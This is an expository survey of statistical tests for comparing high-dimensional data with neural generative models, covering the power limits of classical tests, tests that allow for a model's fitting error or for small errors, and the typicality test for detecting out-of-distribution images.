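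For α = 0.05 and K = 2, the budget is 2.55. A power of one half exceeds α by 0.45 and so uses 0.45², or 0.20, of the budget, which means no test can reach that power in more than 12 directions. Yet for any one direction, a test designed for it would have power of 0.64 if the tester knew the sign of the departure and 0.52 otherwise. A test with equal power in 100 directions has power of at most 0.21 in each.

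A 32-by-32 color image contains 3,072 numbers. If these were independent normal variables, a shift in the mean of each would be an orthogonal direction. A test that treats all the variables alike can have power of at most 0.08 against a shift of two standard errors in one of them, even if it has no power against changes in spread or in the 4.7 million pairwise correlations. For a departure of fixed size, more data quickly raise the limit on the number of directions a test can cover, because K grows with √n. With 2.25 times as many observations, K rises from 2 to 3 and the limit rises from 12 directions to 1,900, though an actual test may cover far fewer.

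The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has power above its significance level against departures from the null hypothesis in every direction, but only barely in most of them. Janssen describes it as most sensitive to changes in the median, with one direction dominating all the others. For any multiple C, in all but a limited number of directions, the test needs a departure at least C times as large as a test aimed at that direction would need. When C is 10, this is equivalent to needing 100 times as much data.

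Janssen called his results unsurprising, but he advised testers to find out which departures the tests in their software favor and to choose a test that suits the departures that matter in their application. Jerzy Neyman's smooth tests, published in 1937, allow this because they give equal weight to a limited set of directions that the tester selects. In a later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen found that even the best achievable average power becomes nearly flat as the number of directions grows.

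### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The rate for smooth densities assumes that the data fill the whole cube. Real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels, but if only the angle changes, the images all lie on a curve. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if the data lie on a surface of dimension d₀, then d₀ replaces d in the detection rate. For data with 3,072 coordinates on a ten-dimensional surface, with s = 1, detecting a distance half as large takes 128 times as many samples, rather than 2^1538 times as many.

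The tester doesn't need to know where the surface is. A grid with b intervals per axis has b^d cells, but the surface passes through only about b^(d₀) of them, and the others stay empty in both samples. The two-sample statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the two counts in each cell, so empty cells add nothing to it. A computer can therefore store only the occupied cells, which never outnumber the observations in the two samples combined.

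The theorem makes strong assumptions. Both distributions must lie exactly on the same surface, and their densities must be smooth along it. For smoothness above s = 1, the surface must also be smooth. The right number of intervals depends on d₀ and s, but running the test at several scales removes the need to know them. If the two distributions may lie on different surfaces, the problem becomes one of comparing shapes. Arias-Castro and colleagues left that case open and speculated that even moderately good performance would require specialized tests that use the geometry. A one-sample test is simpler in this respect, because the stated distribution determines the surface and the tester can cut it into cells directly.

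Another way around the impossibility result is to change the distance instead of making assumptions about the distributions. Hore and Barber add the same amount of random noise to both distributions and measure the total variation distance between the blurred versions. Patterns much finer than the noise, such as the coin-toss halves, then contribute almost nothing to the distance, and useful upper confidence limits become possible for any distributions. For example, two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart have a total variation distance of 0.68, which falls to 0.52 after adding normal noise with standard deviation 1. The limits can still become uninformative if the number of dimensions grows too quickly relative to the sample size. But when both distributions lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, the difficulty depends mainly on the dimension of that subspace.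 The tester has to choose the amount of noise, and a small blurred distance does not rule out differences on a finer scale.

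## What do neural generative models add to the difficulty?

The limits described so far apply even when the tester knows the stated distribution exactly. With a neural generative model, the tester often can't compute the probabilities that the classical tests need. The model's output may also occupy a different part of the data space from the real data. And because the model learned from a finite sample, it never matches the real data's distribution exactly, so a powerful enough test will reject it.

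### What the models do not provide

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs the joint distribution function, and none of the common neural generative models provides one. A normalizing flow can compute the density p at any point, but the distribution function at z is an integral of that density over d variables:

F(z) = ∫ … ∫ p(x₁, …, x_d) dx₁ … dx_d, with each xᵢ running from −∞ to zᵢ

With one variable, a flow makes this integral easy. Suppose the function f that turns data into normally distributed noise is increasing. Observations below z then become noise values below f(z), so F(z) is the normal probability of a value below f(z). With several variables, f bends the box below z into a curved region of the noise space, and there is no general formula for that region's probability. For d variables, a grid with ten points per axis would require 10^d density evaluations, or 10^3072 for a 32-by-32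 color image. *Observable Optimization for Precision Theory* (2025) calls integrals over a network's density prohibitive for images, and explains that researchers developed flows partly to avoid such an integral during training.

Random sampling is the usual way to estimate a region's probability when it can't be computed exactly, but *Efficient CDF Approximations for Normalizing Flows* (2022) reports that these estimates can have unbounded variance. It proposes a method that relates the region's probability to a volume in the noise space and places points along the region's boundary. For images, the boundary is also hard to cover with points because it has only one dimension fewer than the region.

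The simplest estimate is the fraction of generated samples that fall in the box. This fraction is the empirical distribution function of the generated sample, so the tester is now in effect running a two-sample test. The chi-square test needs the probability of each cell, which is also an integral that the tester can estimate by counting. But with 10^20 cells, nearly all the counts would be zero.

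A flow solves the problem of critical values, because running it backward on the data works like the variable-by-variable transformation of Justel, Peña and Zamar. If the model is right, this produces independent normal values, so the same table of critical values works for every flow with the same number of variables. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can still need exponentially many observations.

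Some models, such as generative adversarial networks, produce samples but don't provide a density. Energy-based models provide one only up to an unknown constant, Z. A network gives each data point x an energy E(x), and the density is e^(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the total of e^(−E(x)) over all possible data points. Without Z, the tester can find that one image is twice as likely as another, but not how likely either is. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give the example of a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model with hidden units that each take one of two values. Computing Z for this model requires summing over every combination of those values, which is 1,024 terms for 10 hidden units and about 10^30 for 100. The slope of the log-density doesn't depend on Z, and some newer tests use only that slope.

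### Counting the possible texts

An autoregressive language model can compute the exact probability of any text, but there are too many possible texts for a test to cover. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, sequences of 100 tokens. If all were equally likely, detecting a total variation distance of 0.1 would take a sample of about 10^237 texts, by the square-root rule for cells. Regol, Kroon and Coates (2022), in *Evaluation of Categorical Generative Models*, call tests that follow this rule unusable when the possible outcomes far outnumber the samples. Most token sequences are nonsense, but even if only 20 tokens were plausible at each position, about 10^130 texts would remain, and the test would need a sample of about 10^67.

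For a language model, the tester can compute one kind of distribution function by putting all sequences in dictionary order and finding the total probability of those that come before a given text. This requires adding, at each position, the probabilities of the tokens that come earlier in the order. The one-variable Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then applies, but it can hardly detect errors beyond the opening words. If no opening of ten tokens has a probability above one in a million, no error after the tenth token can shift the distribution function by more than one in a million.

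Text also lacks a first-principles theory, which makes it difficult even to define a language model's accuracy, as Diefenbacher and colleagues point out. Physicists can simulate collisions from theory, but someone testing a language model has only samples of human writing to compare its output with.

### Distributions on different surfaces

A distribution's support is, roughly, the part of the data space where its observations can fall. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that mismatched supports can make two distributions as different as possible, even when their samples look alike.

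A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 color image, which consists of 12,288 numbers. Its outputs then lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions, which have zero volume in the 12,288-dimensional image space. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for networks built from standard layers. It isn't true of every continuous function, since some continuous curves fill an entire square.

Researchers have evidence that real images also lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces usually meet only in a set of lower dimension, as two curves in a plane usually cross only at isolated points. If neither distribution puts any probability on that set, some event has probability 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second. The total variation distance is therefore 1, its maximum. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, the average of ln(p/q) over data from p,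 is infinite whichever distribution is p. Arjovsky and Bottou emphasize that this holds however close together the surfaces are. They also proved that shifting each surface by a small random amount removes any exact alignment with probability 1.

For example, suppose real observations have the form (u, u), with u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated ones have the form (u, u + 0.001). A tester who knew to compare the two coordinates could identify the source of a single observation. But the largest gap between the joint distribution functions is only 0.001, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 1.85 million observations to detect the difference. Any consistent test eventually rejects, but how many observations it needs depends heavily on which differences the test measures.

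Few users of the generated data would care about an error of 0.001, so Arjovsky and Bottou called for a softer measure that accounts for the distance between points. Hore and Barber's blurred total variation distance is one such measure. In this example, adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both coordinates reduces the total variation distance from 1 to about 0.003.

Arjovsky and Bottou also trained a generative adversarial network for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, then froze each generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell toward zero, sometimes within 50 training steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which produced remarkably good images. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the supports were separate. Two normal distributions in 12,288 dimensions overlap everywhere, yet if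 their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every coordinate, the best classifier makes a mistake only about once in 66 million images.

The theorem also describes an idealized case, because image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. A generated image can in principle match a real one exactly, so the total variation distance may be slightly below 1.

Gaps in the real data cause a related problem. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives a toy example in which all the real data are at −2 or +2 and the generator's input is a random number between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that produces both values must also produce every value between them. It could move from one to the other very steeply, so that few samples fall in the gap, but the usual methods of stabilizing training discourage steep functions. Diefenbacher and colleagues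 describe the same weakness in flows, which tend to leave some density in regions that should be empty and to smooth out sharp edges. If one generated sample in 1,000 falls in a gap, a tester who knows where the gap is needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one there.

### Why a powerful enough test rejects every fitted model

Even a model of exactly the right form has errors, because it is fitted to a finite sample. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* by estimating the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 standard normal observations. They then tested the fitted model on fresh data from the original distribution. For all three training sizes, the test rejected the model once the test sample exceeded roughly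 the size of the training sample.

A test of the mean alone shows why. With 10,000 training observations, the fitted mean is typically wrong by about 0.01. The mean of 10,000 test observations has a chance error of the same size, which largely hides the mistake. With a million test observations, the chance error is only 0.001, and the mistake is ten times as large. A test that treats the fitted mean as exact allows only for chance error in the test sample. At the 5 percent level, it therefore rejects this correctly specified model at the following rates, averaged over training samples:

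| Test sample size relative to training sample | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 6% |
| Equal | 17% |
| 10 times | 55% |
| 100 times | 85% |

Testing a fitted distribution on its own training data causes the opposite error, making the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test too lenient. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (2025) stresses that the test data should be independent of the training data, but independence does not remove the error in the fit.

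Badaracco and colleagues also calculated how the error depends on the number of parameters, P. Let θ₀ be the true parameters, θ̂ the estimates from N training observations, and F the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameters. Close to the truth,

KL ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ̂ − θ₀)

The estimation error θ̂ − θ₀ has covariance F⁻¹/N in large samples, so F cancels and the average KL divergence is P/(2N). Each parameter adds 1/(2N), however precisely the data determine it, because a poorly determined parameter has a larger error but each unit of that error changes the distribution less.

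A test can detect a KL divergence of D with roughly 1/D observations. Ignoring constants, a model with P parameters trained on N observations has a divergence of about P/N from the true distribution, so the best possible test starts to reject it at about N/P test observations. For a model with 383 parameters and 100,000 training observations, that is a few hundred. Practical tests need more data, because the best test would have to know the true distribution. The test that Badaracco and colleagues used on such a model began to reject it at about 10,000 observations.

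The formula assumes many more training observations than parameters, so it doesn't apply directly to large neural networks. These networks often have model bias, an error that remains even with unlimited training data because the network can't represent the true distribution exactly. With enough training data, this bias becomes the main error, and adding more data no longer delays rejection.

Generating more samples can't avoid the problem, since they all come from the same imperfect model. Diefenbacher and colleagues write that, with enough generated samples, any statistical test will eventually detect the remaining discrepancies. But with a fixed number of real observations, a test has limited power however many samples the model produces.

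### Including the model's uncertainty in the test

Badaracco and colleagues proposed testing whether the data fit the model within its statistical uncertainty. The null hypothesis is then composite, because it includes both the fitted distribution and others that the same procedure could plausibly have produced from a different training sample. Their method, SIGMA, uses a Gaussian mixture model (a weighted sum of normal distributions) because that model's uncertainty is relatively easy to calculate.

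SIGMA first fits the mixture and uses the Fisher information to estimate how far each combination of parameters could be from the truth. Let v be a set of shifts in these combinations, each measured in units of its own uncertainty. The test then considers two ways to improve the fit to the test data. It can shift the parameters by v, with a penalty of half the sum of the squared shifts, or it can distort the density with 500 overlapping bumps whose heights are α, also with a penalty. If ℓ(v, α) is the improvement in log-likelihood minus the penalties, the statistic is

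t = 2 [max over v and α of ℓ(v, α) − max over v of ℓ(v, 0)]

The second term is the improvement that shifts alone can achieve, so t measures only the misfit that the model's uncertainty can't explain.

The most reliable way to calibrate the test is to simulate data and refit the mixture each time, as with the classical tests of fitted distributions. A faster method assumes that the parameter errors are normally distributed and skips the refitting.

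Badaracco and colleagues tried SIGMA on a two-variable toy distribution with two peaks and a long tail, and on simulated particle jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. A neural network had compressed each jet into four numbers. The table gives the approximate size of the largest test sample for which the median p-value stayed near 0.5, as it should when the null hypothesis is true. Each model was trained on 100,000 observations. The jet results for the composite null are for mixtures of 256 or 512 normal distributions.

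| Test | Toy distribution | Particle jets |
|---|---|---|
| Model treated as exact | 10,000 | Under 10,000 |
| Composite null, normal approximation | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Composite null, refitting | 200,000 | 20,000 |

The test with refitting did better in both cases, but the jet model still failed well before the test sample reached the size of the training sample. A mixture of 128 normal distributions did worse on the jets, probably because it was too simple to describe them. SIGMA doesn't account for the bias of a model that is too simple, and such a model should fail anyway.

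The number of parameters in a mixture grows with the square of the dimension, so SIGMA suits data with only a few variables. Compressing the data first makes the test possible, but the test can then detect only errors that affect the compressed values. Refitting also takes a lot of computation, and checking the calibration requires at least as much real or conventionally simulated data as the tester plans to analyze. Such data may be scarce. A composite null also reduces power, because the model can absorb a real departure that resembles an error in the fit.

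Badaracco and colleagues tested whether neural networks could replace the mixture by combining up to 128 separately trained flows in a weighted sum and treating the weights as uncertain. With 128 flows, this worked for the toy distribution, where the median p-value was still about 0.43 with 200,000 test observations. But changing the weights can't correct an error that all the flows share, and the approach failed for the jets. The composite test gave nearly the same p-values as the test that treated the model as exact, and it rejected the model well before 100,000 observations.

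### Allowing for small errors

Another response is to decide in advance how much error is acceptable. The null hypothesis of a tolerant test is that the distance between the true and stated distributions is at most ε₀, and the alternative is that it is at least ε₁. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies such tests, motivated by particle physics, where simulators only approximate the predictions of theory and physicists don't want to mistake simulator errors for discoveries.

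Tolerance can be expensive. Kania and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Clément Canonne and others on the total variation distance for data in cells. With 10,000 cells and a million observations, the result gives these approximate values, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Tolerance ε₀ | Smallest detectable excess over ε₀ |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |

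A very small tolerance requires no extra observations, but a large one makes testing about as hard as estimating the distance itself. The required sample then grows with the number of cells rather than its square root. For 10 billion cells, a test that accepts distances up to about 0.1 and detects those above 0.2 needs on the order of 10^12 observations, compared with 10^7 to detect a distance of 0.1 with no tolerance.

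Kania and colleagues also found that chi-square statistics can be a poor choice for this purpose. In their simplest model, the data are d measurements, each a true value plus normal noise with standard deviation 1/√n, and the error is the sum of the absolute true values. With no tolerance, the sum of the squared measurements and the sum of their absolute values both achieve the best possible rate. But an acceptable error may be concentrated in one measurement, and squaring magnifies it. A test that uses the sum of squares can allow an error of about d^(1/4)/√n without losing power, while one that uses the sum of absolute values can allow about d^(1/2)/√n. For 10,000 measurements, the second limit is ten times as large.

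*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) recommends reading a failure to reject in a tolerant test as "within tolerance" instead of "identical." Even that can be too generous, because the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference larger than the tolerance. An equivalence test avoids this problem because its null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least some margin, so a rejection is evidence that they are closer than that. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a cheaper drug works like an existing one.

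Equivalence tests can't use total variation distance for continuous data without further assumptions. Hore and Barber's result on upper confidence limits implies that such a test would almost never find two distributions close, even if they were identical. Liu and Gandy instead use kernel distances, which depend on how similar the observations are. They tested their method on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, comparing 1s with a mixture of 1s and 3s. Using a normal approximation led to too many findings of equivalence when the distributions were not equivalent, while resampling kept the error rate at the intended level.

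The equivalence margin is hard to choose. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen power, such as 80 percent, when the model is exactly right. This makes the test usable, but the margin then depends on the sample size as well as on the errors that would matter in practice. With little data, the margin could be wide enough for a poor model to pass as equivalent to the true distribution.

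### Asking which model is better

Someone choosing between models may only need to know which is closer to the data. Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and colleagues argue for comparing models this way in *Informative Features for Model Comparison*, because ordinary tests of generative adversarial networks lead to the "trivial conclusion" that every model is wrong. Their null hypothesis is that the first model is at least as close to the data as the second.

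The result depends on how the tester measures closeness. Jitkrittum and colleagues compare two models near selected points in the data space, such as images of smiling faces. They warn that one model may fit significantly better near some points and the other model near different ones. Their method can also use data held out from the final test to search for the points where the second model has the clearest advantage.

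Gao, Sun and Su (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, compare two generative models by their KL divergence from the true distribution. If p is the true distribution and q is a model, the divergence is the average of ln p minus the average of ln q over real data. The average of ln p is unknown and very hard to estimate in many dimensions, but it is the same for both models, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one divergence from the other. The tester only has to average the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods over the test observations. Gao and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant multiple, the KL divergence is the only member of a large family of distances, the f-divergences, for which this works.

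One study compared a diffusion model using 50 denoising steps with one using 100. The 50-step version's average log-likelihood was lower by 17.02, with a confidence interval from 16.63 to 17.40, so the 100-step version was clearly closer to the data by this measure. The method requires models with computable likelihoods, which rules out generative adversarial networks. It also fails if real data fall where a model gives zero density, because the divergence is then infinite. A relative test can't show that the better model is good enough, since both may be poor.

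### When a rejection is informative

With a large enough sample, a test will eventually reject any imperfect model, and the p-value alone doesn't indicate how large the error is or where it lies. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore say that validation should measure the size and location of the discrepancies. Some uses can also tolerate errors. For example, if a model only proposes candidates that an exact calculation later checks, a poor model wastes time but doesn't lead to false conclusions.

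Rejection matters much more when the model serves as the reference for a scientific test. If physicists search for new particles by comparing collisions with a model of known processes, they can mistake an error in the model for a discovery. Badaracco and colleagues argue that the validation test must then be at least as powerful as the search, because any error that validation misses could later appear as a false signal.

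The sample size at which a given test starts to reject also indicates how large a model's errors are, because larger errors take fewer observations to detect. In the jet experiment, a single flow trained on 100,000 jets began to fail at about 2,000 test jets, and ensembles of flows at about 10,000. An ensemble might therefore be an adequate reference for a similar analysis of 5,000 jets, but it would not be safe to treat either the ensemble or the single flow as exact in an analysis of 100,000.

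## What does a test based only on a model's likelihoods give up?

Nalisnick and colleagues avoided both cells and distribution functions by reducing each data point to one number, its log-likelihood under a model. Their 2019 typicality test compares the average of these numbers with the value expected if the data came from the model. The test can run on images with thousands of dimensions, but it can't detect a wrong distribution whose average log-likelihood matches the expected value.

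### Higher likelihoods for the wrong images

The simplest test of this kind flags a data point if its likelihood is low, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed that this test can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles. They computed its likelihoods for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images, including those used for training.

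Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 for SVHN. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical SVHN house number was about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. An autoregressive model called PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way, as did models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods.

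Simple pixel statistics partly explain this. SVHN has about the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the foreign data have the same mean but a variance of 0.8 in each dimension. Their average log-likelihood is then higher than that of samples from the model by 0.1 × 3,072, or about 307. Fading real images toward gray also raised their likelihood under Glow, and images of a single constant color had the highest likelihoods of all.

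Yet a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate house numbers or blank images. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 that typical sets explain why.

### Typical sets

The standard normal distribution in d dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but when d is large, its samples lie far from there. If r is a sample's distance from the origin, r² is the sum of the d squared coordinates, each of which has mean 1. So r² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which keeps r close to √d. With 3,072 dimensions, √d is 55.4, and more than 99.9 percent of samples lie between 53 and 58 from the origin. The density at the origin is e^(d/2), or about 10^667, times the density at radius √d, but the region around the origin has so little volume that samples practically never fall there.

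Claude Shannon's concept of a typical set, from 1948, extends this idea to other distributions. The entropy H of a distribution p is the average of −ln p(x) over its own samples. A sequence of n points belongs to the typical set if

|−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ) − H| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. For one point from the standard normal distribution, the left-hand side is |r² − d|/2, so the typical set is a thin shell, or annulus, around radius √d. For any ε, a long enough sequence of samples falls in the typical set with a probability above 1 − ε. The theorem is about long sequences, but a single image can act like one if its log-likelihood is a sum of many independent terms.

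### The algorithm

For a neural network, nobody can work out the shape of the typical set, but a tester can check whether a batch of n images belongs to it:

1. Average −ln p(x) over the training data to estimate the entropy H.
2. Draw 50 batches of n images, with replacement, from held-out data that played no part in training. For each batch, find the absolute difference between its average of −ln p(x) and the estimate of H.
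3. Take the 99th percentile of these differences as the threshold.
4. Compute the same difference for the new batch, and flag the batch if the difference exceeds the threshold.

The tester completes the first three steps in advance, so testing a new batch only requires computing n likelihoods and a sum. The held-out data correct for overfitting, which gives training images higher likelihoods than new images of the same kind.

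The first step estimates H from the training data, although H is defined as an average over the model's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues tried using generated samples, but their likelihoods were more spread out and the test usually became weaker. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the share of flagged 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a collection of pictures of letters, fell from 100 percent to zero. Using the training data works better but changes the null hypothesis. The test then checks whether new images have the same average likelihood as the training images. This is closer to a two-sample test than to a goodness-of-fit test of the model, and samples from the model itself could fail it.

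### What the test cannot detect

If the data come from another distribution q, the batch average of −ln p(x) approaches its expected value under q as n grows. The test can detect q reliably only if that expected value differs from H. As Nalisnick and colleagues put it, the test is consistent unless the typical set of q lies inside the model's.

Some very large errors meet this condition. Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and a faulty generator always returns the same point, at radius √d. The total variation distance between the two is 1, the maximum, but the test statistic is always zero, so the test never flags the generator, however large the batch.

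Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, give another example: normal samples whose coordinates have all been made positive. Changing the signs of coordinates does not change r, so the typicality test flags these data no more often than genuine samples. A test based on the sum of the observations can detect them from only two observations. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared length of the sum is then about 25 standard deviations above its expected value for genuine samples. But this test misses a single observation at the origin, which the typicality test flags.

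The typical set grows with the model's entropy, so a model of varied data leaves more room for foreign data to go undetected. Nalisnick and colleagues defend the loss of consistency by writing that "it is not uncommon to sacrifice consistency for generality" in goodness-of-fit testing. Their example is the chi-square test compared with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

The comparison with the chi-square test is only partly fair. A chi-square test with fixed cells gives up consistency for generality, but a tester with more data can use finer cells and miss less. The typicality test checks one average at every sample size, so it cannot be refined this way, and it would miss the same differences even if the model were perfect. Among the classical tests, it is most like the t-test, which compares only means.

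### Results against other tests

Nalisnick and colleagues compared their test with a t-test and a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, both applied to the log-likelihoods. They also tried two kernel tests, which use the model's gradients to compare the images themselves, and the annulus method, which runs a flow backward to turn an image into noise and checks whether the noise lies near radius √d. The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that each test flagged with Glow as the model, at an intended false-alarm rate of 1 percent. ImageNet is a large and varied collection of photographs.

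| Training data | Foreign images | Batch size | Typicality | t-test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Annulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98 | 95 | 0 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2 | 42 | 44 | 0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 29 | 15 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74 | 72 | 89 | 57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 10 | 69 | 67 | 61 | 100 |
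| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The typicality test solved the original puzzle with batches of ten images, but it missed more than half of the SVHN batches when each had only two. The t-test did about as well in every row, as expected, because both tests compare the same average.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works here because log-likelihoods are single numbers. It compares their whole distribution, so it can also detect a change in spread or shape. It did best when Glow was trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 images. With batches of two, it never rejected. The large-sample formula probably explains this, because at that size it gives even the largest possible gap, D = 1, a p-value of about 0.04, too high to reject at the 1 percent level. With batches of ten and a model trained on SVHN, it raised false alarms 8 percent of the time, while the typicality test raised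 almost none.

The annulus method gave erratic results. It assumes that a flow turns real images into standard normal noise, but *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), which introduced the method, reports that Glow mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to average radii between 42 and 54 instead of the expected 55.4. The method also leaves out the part of the likelihood that measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes space. In the 2018 experiments, this part accounted for SVHN's high likelihoods, since the noise densities alone were slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

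Tests based only on likelihoods failed most clearly with a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST. The typicality test flagged only 1 percent of 25-image NotMNIST batches, and the other two likelihood-based tests did no better, while the two kernel tests flagged 99 and 100 percent. The likelihoods of the letters and the clothing overlapped almost completely, so the information that separated them was in the images themselves. With the same model and batch size, though, the kernel tests flagged only 59 and 70 percent of MNIST batches, while the typicality test flagged all of them. The kernel tests were also too slow for quick decisions about color images.

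When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged only about 20 percent of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, even with 150 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. But for the test to be inconsistent, the foreign data's typical set must lie inside the model's, which is the reverse of that relationship. The two datasets' similar likelihoods are enough to explain the result. When Glow was trained on CelebA, the average negative log-likelihood of CIFAR images was even closer to the estimated entropy than that of new CelebA images, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the CelebA ones.

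### Do the models or the likelihoods fail?

Typical sets explain how an image can have a high density and still almost never appear among a model's samples, but they don't show that the model's densities are right. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates how a model of the wrong form can get them wrong. A single normal distribution fitted to two separate clusters has its highest density between them, where there are hardly any data.

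Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that such errors are the more plausible explanation. A house number should never appear among samples from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, however many are drawn, so a correct model should give it zero density. The total error can be tiny. Suppose there are a million equally likely real images and 100 foreign ones, and the model moves 0.01 percent of the probability from the real images to the foreign ones. Each foreign image then has a slightly higher probability than each real one, but the model generates a foreign image only once in 10,000 samples, and the average log-likelihood of real images falls by only 0.0001.

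Zhang and colleagues also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. In 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, the all-heads sequence is not typical, although it is about 10^119 times as probable as any particular sequence with 750 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. High probability and small size therefore can't be the reason for preferring the typical set. Zhang and colleagues think the typicality test helps because it corrects for models that give foreign images too much density.

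More generally, for any test that judges a single data point by one number, some wrong distributions are provably indistinguishable from the right one. The proof works by moving probability among points that share the same value of that number, which changes the distribution but not the test's results. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on likelihoods has the same limit. As batches grow, its chance of detecting a given change in the distribution of the likelihoods approaches 1, but larger batches don't help it detect changes that leave that distribution the same.

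Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a better model wouldn't be enough, because density depends on how the tester represents the data. Applying an invertible function to the data divides the density at each point by the factor by which the function stretches volume there. Transforming the variables in sequence, as Justel, Peña and Zamar did, can make any continuous distribution with positive density on a convex region uniform on the unit cube. The density is then 1 everywhere on the cube and the entropy is 0, so the typicality statistic is zero and the test passes every batch, even though the transformed data contain the same information as before.

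Less extreme changes also matter. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the tester squares every value, this subtracts ln(2x) from the log-density for each value x. With 3,072 values per image, an image with every value at 0.2 gains about 4,300 nats relative to one with every value at 0.8, which is nearly twice the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow.

Recent evidence suggests that improving the models may not help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that models with the worst likelihoods on held-out data detected foreign images poorly, but detection eventually declined as the likelihoods improved further. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows mostly outperformed fully trained ones at detection, using a score computed layer by layer. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues'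 example, which shows that likelihoods on real data reveal almost nothing about errors elsewhere, but they mean that a tester can't choose a model for this purpose by its likelihood on held-out data.

### Later tests

Many applications need a decision about each image, so later researchers have often tested one image at a time. They usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen foreign image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bergamin and colleagues trained two Glow models on Fashion-MNIST with different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. The models reached similar likelihoods, but the typicality test's AUC for MNIST digits was 0.70 with one optimizer and 0.48 with the other.

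They then combined the typicality test with a score test, which measures how strongly an image would pull the model's parameters away from their fitted values. They combined the two p-values, p₁ and p₂, into the statistic −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂), which has a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom if the tests are independent and the null hypothesis is true. For the digits, the combined test had an AUC of 0.88 with one Glow model and 0.86 with the other. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, its AUC was below 0.6 with every model.

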